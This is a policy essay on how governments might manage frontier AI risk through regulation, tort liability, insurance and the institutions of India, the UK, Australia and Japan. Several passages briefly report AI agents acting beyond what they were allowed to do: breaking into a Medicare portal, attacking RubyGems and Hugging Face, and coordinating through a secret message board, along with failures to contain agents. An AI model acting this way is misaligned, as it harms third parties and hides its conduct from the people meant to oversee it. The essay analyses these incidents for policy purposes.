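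In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow down, as part of a plan for regulation. Sacks answered that they were free to do so, but opposed suspending competition law to let them agree on it together, because he thought they would form a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the companies too, but thinks a race between unregulated firms is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Under Sacks's approach, the first company to slow down would be at a disadvantage. A legal minimum would bind every American competitor at once, without the companies having to make a deal.

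A US safety regulator would not bind a Chinese developer, so the argument that regulation would help China win the AI race depends on how much the rules would slow American companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that the abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the government every few months, which would not slow them enough to lose a technological lead. Security requirements could help protect that lead, because a rival that steals a model's weights doesn't have to train its own model.

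The argument is much stronger against a long pause by one country. Even then, staying ahead doesn't protect a country from an accident in one of its own laboratories.

### What regulation has cost innovation so far

The best evidence that digital regulation slows innovation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2014 to 2019 to compare the change in start-up investment in the EU after the law took effect with the change in the United States over the same period. This comparison removes trends common to both places.

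The number of EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to deals in American start-ups, and the amount invested fell by 13%. Deals by EU investors also fell by 13%, but not by a statistically significant amount. The effects were strongest for new and data-related companies. This is fairly good evidence, though anything else that affected only Europe at the time could have influenced the result.

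*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect in data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell almost as much, which suggests that some of the missing apps would have been valuable.

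The researchers also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. However, GDPR also applied to developers outside Europe who handled Europeans' data, so unaffected apps were hard to find for comparison. The study's estimate that consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps excludes the benefits of privacy.

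GDPR did this damage by imposing costs on many small firms with uncertain revenue. Frontier AI laws mostly exempt such firms. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's RAISE Act has the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's SB 53. Companies that large already have lawyers and compliance staff. According to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would formalise what leading developers were already doing.

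Estimates of compliance costs also depend heavily on how many firms a rule covers. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines California's proposed privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions, which could cover up to 52,326 businesses. The official estimate of their first-year cost was about $1 billion. Officials expected the abandoned federal reporting rule on frontier models to require 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each.

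Industry groups called that figure far too low. Rinehart asked three AI models for estimates, a rough method, and got 280 to 1,140 hours per company in the first year. A technology executive outside the AI industry put the annual cost as high as $815,500. Even that is less than 0.2% of $500 million in revenue. By comparison, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars.

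The EU AI Act looks much more expensive by some estimates. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 for some systems, or as much as 17% on top of development costs. An overhead of 17% is plausible for a modest product, but there is no reason to expect the cost of paperwork to grow in proportion for a billion-dollar model.

These figures are of little use for estimating the cost of licensing, which comes mainly from delay rather than paperwork. GDPR doesn't make companies wait for approval before they launch, so the studies of it don't measure the cost of waiting. Customers would bear much of that cost, including small firms that build products on frontier models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that users, not developers, may get most of the economic value of frontier AI. A law that binds only five companies could therefore still be expensive if it kept their models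 off the market for long.

### Waiting for evidence and waiting for harm

Light-touch governments promise to act when they need to. If they mean after deaths or huge losses, that approach works for products like toasters but is too late for a catastrophe. If they mean when there is evidence of danger, the promise is more reasonable, because test results and near misses can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but someone has to collect that evidence.

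Critics of disclosure laws sometimes blur this distinction, as when an analyst quoted by Semafor complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". If the law penalised only tangible harm, the government would lack the paperwork it needs to anticipate a catastrophe.

Winter and Bullock offer perhaps the best version of the wait-for-evidence position. They oppose heavy regulation for now, but want governments to spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers all take years. If officials start only when the danger is unmistakable, Winter and Bullock expect it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

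A government that acts only when needed must notice the warning, decide on a response and enforce it before the harm occurs. The signs so far are not encouraging. Europe took just over two years to start enforcing GDPR after adopting it, about twice as long as AI models needed to master most of UK AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. The warning can also come late, as it did after the Medicare break-in.

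To keep its promise, a light-touch government would have to measure at least:

- what the strongest models can do, including those that companies use only internally;
- how easily attackers can bypass a model's safeguards or steal its weights;
- how often models take unauthorised actions, including those that cause no damage;
- how soon open-weight and foreign models gain the same abilities, which limits how much time a restriction can buy;
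- how long the government itself would need to restrict a model.

Developers hold most of this information. Voluntary testing by CAISI can serve as an "early alert system" without licensing, as an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues, but only for models and incidents that companies choose to share. Even a legal duty to report may miss important cases. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack under the EU's rules, perhaps because it's unclear which incidents the duty covers. Winter and Bullock would add independent audits and whistleblower protections, and expect both to cost companies little.

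A government also has to decide in advance which findings would make it act. LawAI reports that by late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats doesn't settle whether those failures were enough to justify government action. Without an agreed trigger, opponents of regulation can respond that nobody died whenever supporters cite an incident as proof of danger.

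The measurements must be able to support either looser or stricter rules. Lawfare quotes Amodei's view that an honest search for evidence of danger "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger", in which case a government should leave developers alone or relax the rules it has. If the search finds evidence of danger, the government must already have the legal power to restrict a model that day, because there may not be time to pass a new law.

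## Can lawsuits and insurance make developers careful enough?

A government that doubts its own ability to judge frontier models could leave that judgment to developers and make them pay for any harm if they are wrong. David Sacks's preference for relying on the courts rests on this idea. Tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever harmed them, already applies to AI companies, so this approach needs no new agency.

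In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell explains how the threat of being sued prevents accidents. In his basic model, a company can make an accident less likely by spending more on care. Society does best when the sum of that spending and the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is lowest. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes bears both, so it chooses the amount of care that is best for society without an official telling it what to do.

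Courts can apply either of two main rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. In the basic model, both rules lead companies to take the right level of care, but negligence requires the court to work out what that level is.

### When liability works better than regulation

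Shavell argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) that the choice between liability and safety regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability works well when companies understand a risk better than officials do. AI developers know their models best, which favours liability. But even they don't know how likely a catastrophe is, and the threat of a lawsuit can discourage them from finding out. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, points out that a company's safety tests can help a plaintiff prove the company knew of a danger (*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*). That could expose the company to punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Liability also lets each company decide whether to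 release a model based on its own estimate of the risk, so the most overconfident developer may release the most dangerous model.

A company may also avoid a lawsuit because nobody can trace the harm to it. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that a model was involved. The victims of the RubyGems attack did not know for four months that an AI developer might be responsible. Shavell's remedy is to raise the damages, so that a company with a one in four chance of being caught pays four times the harm, but this works only if the company has the money.

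Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to supervise everyone all the time. But Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. And with only five to ten American companies at the frontier, supervising them would be fairly cheap.

### When the damage exceeds what the company can pay

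A developer's ability to pay matters most for catastrophic risk. For example, a developer with $500 billion in assets might have a model with a 0.4% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. A precaution costing $10 billion a year would halve that chance.

The precaution saves society an expected $20 billion a year (0.2% of $10 trillion), twice what it costs. But the company can't lose more than the $500 billion it has, so its expected liability falls by only $1 billion a year (0.2% of $500 billion). A company that cared only about its own money would not spend $10 billion to save $1 billion. It would need $5 trillion in assets to break even on the precaution.

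Shavell gives the general form in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Society wants to minimise x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident and h is the harm. The company instead minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues and y is the company's assets. Once the harm exceeds those assets, a worse disaster doesn't increase what the company pays. If victims had only a 50% chance of suing successfully, the saving in the example would fall to $500 million.

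The example is invented, and real executives have other reasons to avoid a disaster, including their reputations and their own lives. It also doesn't apply to every event that legally counts as a catastrophe. A company with $500 billion could easily pay for $1 billion of property damage, the minimum in California's definition, so liability may work quite well for disasters near that size.

Liability can even make a company more reckless after an accident. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused enormous harm and expects the judgment to bankrupt it. While the case is in court, the developer might gamble on a risky new model that could earn enough to save it, since it has little left to lose.

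### Negligence or strict liability

Under current American law, developers clearly have a duty to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), the authors give three examples of when a developer could plausibly be liable:

- a computer worm that a model wrote during testing escapes and damages machines around the world;
- a model that a user has told to make money hacks into bank accounts;
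- a criminal builds a worm using a model that the developer released without reasonable safeguards.

Courts treat a company's failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, so a voluntary safety commitment can have some legal force. Following common practice isn't a complete defence, because American courts also consider whether that practice was reasonable, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

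The law is less clear about when a developer must pay for harm that a criminal causes with its model. States already disagree about whether gun makers are liable for shootings, and they may disagree about AI too. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability because the total would be enormous, as it would be in a catastrophe.

Negligence has an advantage over strict liability when a disaster could bankrupt the company. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways of releasing a model. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might decide that a company that chose the safer release was careful and owes nothing.

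This helps in the earlier example, but not enough. If courts excused any company that took the $10 billion precaution, taking it would remove the company's whole expected liability of $2 billion a year (0.4% of $500 billion). That is double what the company would save under strict liability, but only a fifth of what the precaution costs.

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, prefers strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where the law already applies this rule. Weil argues that negligence law can't deal with a model that fails in a way nobody knew how to prevent, because there is no precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling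 a drug too dangerous for anyone to use.

Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability would make a developer pay for all the harm from a model while others received much of the benefit. A developer might then withhold a security tool that would prevent more attacks than it enabled. Strict liability saves victims from having to prove carelessness, which is useful when the evidence is inside the company, but it doesn't help when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay.

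### What the courts have done so far

The first major lawsuits are about chatbots and individual deaths. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a case against Character.AI, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after long conversations with its chatbot. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones.

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that its chatbot encouraged him and that the company cut planned safety testing from months to a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable care. Seven more suits followed that November, and in December an estate sued over a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly supported his delusions about her. Ramakrishnan's 2026 survey lists about a dozen suits against AI developers and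 reports settlements but no verdict.

Liability is fairly well suited to these cases because the victims are identifiable, there are records of what the chatbot wrote, and the companies can afford to pay. The lawsuits have also publicized claims about rushed testing, which is one way for outsiders to learn what happens inside these companies.

Tort law is less suited to the 2026 hacking incidents. Ramakrishnan notes that it generally offers no compensation when an AI agent repeatedly gets into someone's database but the only loss is the cost of investigating and protecting it. Much of the damage from near misses is this kind of loss. He proposes that courts extend the developer's duty of care to cover acts by an AI agent that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

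Some legislators have changed liability rules, and others have proposed changes. California has barred defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because the AI acted autonomously. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties. The European Union's revised product liability law expressly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. These changes make it easier for victims to win lawsuits, but they don't help victims collect damages from a bankrupt company.

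### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages as an answer to the limited-assets problem. Nobody could collect compensation after the worst disasters, so courts would charge developers for the risk earlier. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the catastrophic risk it took as well as for the actual damage.

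Suppose the developer in the example has a 20% chance of a near miss each year, and one near miss in 50 becomes the $10 trillion disaster. The company could pay only $500 billion of that, leaving $9.5 trillion uncovered. A court could charge one fiftieth of the uncovered amount, $190 billion, in punitive damages for each near miss. If the precaution halved the chance of a near miss to 10%, it would save the company $19 billion a year in expected punitive damages, plus the original $1 billion. The $20 billion total equals the benefit to society, so the company would now take the precaution.

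This is the only change to tort law considered here that solves the problem in principle, but it would be hard to carry out. A court would have to estimate the chance that a near miss would have become a disaster, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. If the true chance were higher than about one in 19, the damages would again exceed the company's assets. Someone must also have suffered a harm that the law recognises. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and a near miss may cause almost no harm to compensate.

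Developers would also have a strong incentive to hide near misses. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in, even though it didn't face a $190 billion penalty. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or disclose harm, and personal liability for executives who don't hire independent investigators before a catastrophe. Those penalties would help, but someone would still have to discover the concealment.

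### Why insurers may not fill the gap

A government could require developers to insure themselves against harms larger than they could pay for. If the developer in the example had to buy full cover, a fair premium would be $40 billion a year without the precaution (0.4% of $10 trillion) and $20 billion with it. The company would take the precaution to get the discount. An insurer that checked the company's safety work would act rather like a private regulator.

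This requires an insurer that can measure the risk and afford the loss. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, had well under $1 trillion of capital in 2025, so they could not cover a $10 trillion disaster. Van der Merwe and his co-authors point out that insurers may find an unprecedented risk of unknown size impossible to insure, and that they usually insist on a cap on what they pay out. The limited-assets problem would then return for losses above the cap.

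Insurers have mostly been moving away from AI risk. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading through general liability policies and the professional policies that cover a firm's mistakes. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counts 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in the United States and finds no product from a state-licensed insurer to replace the lost cover. Many other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

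Most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI, not to the companies that build frontier models. But the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that insurers were also reluctant to offer OpenAI and Anthropic enough cover, so the two developers were considering using investors' money to settle possible claims. Insurers also avoid risks they can't price, so exclusions don't show that a catastrophe is likely, only that a government can't count on the insurance market to supervise developers in place of a regulator.

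### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover the worst possible reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without protection from ruinous lawsuits. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combined compulsory private insurance with a government guarantee and a limit on total liability.

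The industry now provides most of the cover itself. Operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, the operators of every large reactor in the country contribute to a shared fund, up to about $158 million per reactor before a surcharge. Together, the insurance and the fund provide roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that, and Congress has promised to consider further compensation. For the most serious accidents, operators also give up many of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

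A similar scheme for AI would guarantee victims some money quickly, and a shared fund would give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But the scheme would do little to deter the largest disasters. A $16 billion fund would cover 0.16% of the harm in the example. Even if the careless developer had to pay all $16 billion itself, the precaution would reduce its expected bill by only $32 million a year. An AI fund would also have far fewer contributors than the nuclear one, which draws on more than 90 reactors.

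Congress relied on a regulator, not Price-Anderson, to make reactors safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects them, and can order an operator to shut one down. If Congress copied the insurance for AI without the regulator, AI companies would be protected from the largest claims, and nobody would require the precautions that those claims might have encouraged.

### Using liability and regulation together

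In Shavell's model, it is usually best to combine regulation with liability. A regulator sets a minimum level of care, and the threat of being sued leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the minimum. The regulator can then set a lower minimum than it would need without liability, which spares safer companies some unnecessary expense. But if a company's assets are small enough compared with the harm it could cause, the threat of being sued won't lead it to do more than the minimum.

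Protecting developers from lawsuits in exchange for meeting safety standards is risky. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they obtain a safety certificate from a government-authorised private body. This would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would weaken their incentive to do more than the certificate requires, so the requirements would have to be good.

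Weil still wants AI governance to rely mainly on liability (*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, 2024). Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal in September 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were appearing, and he concluded that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and empower independent parties to check that they do so before anyone is harmed.

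## How do India, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan manage frontier risk without a regulator?

India, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan have each set up a safety institute, but none has a law that lets a public body order a frontier developer to take precautions or withdraw a dangerous model. The governments differ in how much they can learn about a model before its release and which older laws they could use in an emergency.

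| Function | India | United Kingdom | Australia | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Safety institute studies models, with no right of access | UK AISI tests leading American models before release, by agreement | Safety institute tests models, with no right of access | Companies must cooperate with the government, but face no penalty if they refuse |
| Judging | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
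| Requiring | Existing laws on uses of AI | Existing laws on uses of AI | Existing laws on uses of AI | Existing laws, plus official advice |
| Stopping | Can block a website or app inside India | No power written for AI models | Can direct operators of critical infrastructure during a serious cyberattack | No power written for AI models |
| Learning | Victims report cyberattacks; an AI incident database is planned | Essential services report cyberattacks | Critical infrastructure operators report cyberattacks | Government can study cases of harm and give advice |

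### India

In March 2024 India's IT ministry told large platforms to get government permission before offering untested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the demand about two weeks later.

The ministry then appointed a committee to write the AI Governance Guidelines, which the government released in November 2025. "Innovation over Restraint" is one of the guidelines' seven principles. In the text published through the Press Information Bureau, the committee concludes that India doesn't need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". It wants sector regulators to govern uses of AI, not the underlying technology. It also advises them to avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary", so the government could still require them later.

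The committee proposed an AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser, to coordinate ministries and regulators, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to brief the group on new capabilities and risks. India's existing AI Safety Institute would test models and draft standards. All three could advise the government about a dangerous model, but under the proposal none would have power over the model's developer. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau still described the Governance Group and the Expert Committee as recommendations.

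In the guidelines, the committee lists loss of control as one of six categories of risk. It warns that advanced systems might create covert ways to communicate and cause "disruptive loss of control" by working together. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents used a secret message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face.

The committee's remedies would not have prevented that attack. The committee recommends human approval at critical decision points, automatic circuit breakers where people are too slow, and regular monitoring, especially in critical sectors. A bank or power company could take these precautions when it installs an AI system, but OpenAI's agents were still inside OpenAI's own research environment. None of the examples in the committee's six categories concerns biological weapons, the other main route to catastrophe.

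The committee wants India's assessment of AI risks to rest on "empirical evidence of harm". This is sensible for deepfakes and discrimination, which have many victims whose cases can be studied, but evidence of harm from a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

The proposed incident database would help more if it recorded near misses. The committee wants companies, regulators and the public to submit reports, with confidentiality for organisations that report themselves and no threat of penalties. A similar approach has worked in aviation because pilots report more mistakes when they don't expect punishment. But foreign developers would have no duty to report, and under the action plan the database would launch in the medium term.

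India already has a stricter rule for cyberattacks. Since 2022, companies have had to report many types of attack to the national computer emergency team within six hours of noticing them. This duty falls mainly on the victim, who may not know that an AI agent was responsible. The RubyGems staff, for example, did not know. The developer has the agent's logs but may be in another country.

The Indian government has more direct influence over domestic developers. It subsidises access to more than 38,000 AI chips, and when it published the guidelines it was paying up to a quarter of the computing costs of four start-ups building Indian models. It could make safety testing a condition of that support without passing a law. None of the four is known to have built a frontier model, so such a condition would matter more in future than it would now.

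The government can also block websites and apps on grounds such as national security, as it did with TikTok in 2020. It could use this power to cut off Indian users from a dangerous chatbot, although the model would keep running abroad. The government is also willing to make binding rules when a harm is visible. In February 2026 it introduced rules on labelling AI-generated content and removing unlawful deepfakes quickly.

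### The United Kingdom

The British government has come closer than the other three to regulating frontier models, but has repeatedly put off doing so. Its 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators. By February 2024, Computer Weekly reported, the government said it would consider binding rules for the most powerful systems because voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk". In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies building those systems, but it did not introduce a bill after winning.

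UK AISI has filled part of the gap. It has no legal right to see models, so it depends on agreements with developers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Business and Trade Committee in July that the institute had evaluated all the main recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He said that no other country outside the United States had this access, and that Britain had won it through the skill of its testers.

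This is a real achievement, and a legal right of access would be little use to a government whose staff couldn't test the models. But access can be incomplete. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Narayan that UK AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was so short. Narayan disputed the suggestion that the institute hadn't evaluated the models, and offered to show the committee the full set of tests.

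Maynard then asked whether Britain could stop a model's release. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan replied, adding that it couldn't stop capable Chinese models either. He argued that Britain should therefore concentrate on making its infrastructure and public services more resilient. Resilience is worth paying for whatever happens to regulation, because no British law can recall an open-weight model. But delaying the most capable model could still give hospitals and utilities time to fix their software before attackers get an equivalent, so the existence of Chinese models is a weak argument against having any power to stop a release.

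The incidents of 2026 increased the pressure on the UK government. In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far new rules should go.

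On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, the most detailed official criticism of the British arrangement so far. It identifies ten gaps, nine of which correspond to the five functions:

- **Finding out:** no legal right of access to models, no independent check on developers' safety claims, and too little protection for whistleblowers.
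- **Judging:** no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable.
- **Requiring:** weak controls on training, containment and internal deployment, no duty to produce safety evidence before release, and too few safeguards for releases that nobody can undo.
- **Stopping:** no power to restrict or halt deployment.
- **Learning:** no compulsory incident reporting.

The tenth gap is that victims lack adequate ways to hold companies liable.

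The MPs want a regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could stop a dangerous model. Keeping the two apart makes sense because developers may be franker with testers who can't punish them, but this would achieve little unless the testers could pass serious findings to the regulator. The committee also proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

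The government has not accepted the case for a regulator. Two days after the report came out, it answered a different parliamentary inquiry by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called this "a dangerous tipping point". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for an international agreement that he calls the Manchester Compact:

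- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham hopes that the G20 countries will agree to the compact at their summit in November 2027. He indicated that common international principles should come before a British AI bill, and the government has set no date for the bill. But he acknowledged that governments might need to start putting safeguards in place before the summit.

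In the meantime, Burnham is relying on a new Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, more money for testing and cyber defence, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would toughen security rules for data centres and essential services and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would help Britain withstand an attack by an AI agent, but Burnham conceded that it doesn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI. If an agent broke into a hospital's computer systems, the hospital would have to report it, but the agent's developer might not.

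The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes the previous UK Conservative government's conditions for legislating. Existing protections and legal powers would have to be inadequate, and ministers would have to doubt that every relevant company would carry out its voluntary measures properly and have identified a targeted remedy.

All of these conditions now seem to be met. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that UK AISI has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Narayan has said Britain can't stop a model, OpenAI was slow to disclose its agents' attacks, and MPs have proposed remedies. Burnham's government isn't bound by its predecessor's conditions,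 but it hasn't published its own, so it isn't known what evidence would lead it to act.

### Australia

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, including risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. It suggested applying them to advanced general-purpose models as well, because nobody could foresee every use of such a model. Developers would have had to test these models before release and monitor them afterwards.

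Business groups warned about the cost of mandatory guardrails. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the plan for them until officials had checked whether existing laws were enough. On similar reasoning, the National AI Plan, published that December, relies on existing laws and regulators, supported by voluntary guidance, and leaves out the mandatory guardrails.

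The plan also provided about A$30 million for an AI Safety Institute, which was due to open in early 2026. Its job is to test models, track emerging risks and tell ministers and regulators where the law falls short. It could warn the government about a dangerous model, but it has no power to demand access to one or delay its release.

The Medicare portal breach was an early test of this arrangement, and the institute learned of it only three months after the break-in. Compulsory reporting, which the official review suggested, would help with finding out about incidents and learning from them, but the government would still have no specific power to require precautions or stop a model.

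Australia has one unusually strong power, which Parliament created for other purposes. Its critical infrastructure law lets the government direct the operator of an important facility, including some data centres, to act during a serious cyberattack, or have its cyber agency intervene as a last resort. This might let officials shut down an AI agent running on Australian computers. But the agent that broke into the Medicare portal belonged to an American company, and the law gives officials no practical way to switch off a computer in the United States.

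### Japan

Japan is the only one of the four with a general law on AI, though it has no penalties. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to encourage research and adoption. The Act created an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including the whole Cabinet, and required it to draw up a national plan. The Cabinet adopted the first plan that December.

Two of the Act's provisions bear on safety. One requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures. The other directs the government to study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice. So if officials learned of a dangerous model, they could question its developer and recommend changes. A developer that refused would face embarrassment, and perhaps worse treatment from officials in future, but no fine under the Act.

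Official advice without legal force may work better in Japan than elsewhere, because Japanese companies depend on good long-term relations with their ministries and often follow such advice. A developer in San Francisco has less to lose by ignoring it, and even a cooperative company might ignore advice to delay its most profitable product while a competitor was catching up.

Japan has had an AI Safety Institute since February 2024. It publishes guides to testing and works with its foreign counterparts, but it can't require developers to use the guides. If a foreign model is dangerous, Japan's government can only try to persuade its developer to act or use laws written for other purposes, such as privacy and criminal law.

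### Can sector regulators reach a model before anyone uses it?

All four governments rely heavily on regulators that are each responsible for one sector or type of harm. Most of these regulators can act only after someone puts a model to use.

Medicines regulators in Britain and Australia generally treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A company that sells an AI tool for diagnosing cancer needs to satisfy the regulator, but the company that built the underlying model usually doesn't. The regulator would have no obvious reason to examine that model, even though it might help someone make a pathogen.

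Since January 2025, British financial regulators have been able to demand information from outside suppliers, and give them directions, if the Treasury designates them as critical to the financial system. An AI developer could qualify if enough banks depended on its models. However, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers by January 2026, when a Commons committee criticised the delay. The powers also concern services to financial firms, so they would be a poor fit for an unreleased model that no bank had used.

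Data protection regulators have the best chance of acting early, because developers often train models on personal data. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, raised concerns. Meta resumed about three months later with a simpler way for users to object. A regulator without special AI powers can therefore delay training. But its legal concern is how the company uses personal data, so a developer could satisfy every privacy rule and still build a model that helps people make weapons.

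Enforcing privacy law against a foreign company can also take years. The same regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about £7.5 million in May 2022. Clearview argued that British law didn't apply to it and won its first appeal. A higher tribunal largely sided with the regulator in October 2025. In India, most duties under the main data protection law don't take effect until 2027.

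Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies across sectors. It requires employers to protect both their staff and the public from risks created by their work, as far as is reasonably practicable. An inspector can order an activity to stop if it risks serious injury. In principle, this power could cover a dangerous experiment at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. But the inspector would have to know about the experiment and be able to judge it, and nobody appears to have tried to use the law this way.

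Adding more sector regulators wouldn't solve the problem. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes many British regulators each dealing with some AI harms, with no body coordinating them. It also finds that the law doesn't target the people who create AI systems, and that developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their products. The government's preference for specialist regulators is reasonable for a biased hiring tool, but much less so when a developer uses a system internally, because no customer or sector is involved yet.

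### How much leverage does a country have over foreign developers?

Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China. Narayan told MPs that none of the three companies giving UK AISI access was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there. This understates Britain's leverage, because Google DeepMind, though American-owned, has its headquarters in London, where a British regulator could question staff and inspect records. India, Australia and Japan have no comparable company in their jurisdictions.

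A country without AI developers can still press foreign ones to accept testing by threatening to close its market. Suppose a developer earns 3% of its revenue in a country that requires a month of testing before each yearly release. The delay would cost the developer at most a twelfth of that 3%, or 0.25% of its revenue. Leaving the country would cost the full 3%, so the developer has good reason to accept the test.

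If the same government demanded that the developer hold the model back everywhere for a month, the delay could cost the developer up to 8% of its revenue, and leaving that country's market would be cheaper. Four countries of that size would together account for 12% of revenue, which might be enough to win the worldwide delay. Even a smaller group might have some influence, because customers could keep paying for the previous model during the delay, which would lower its cost.

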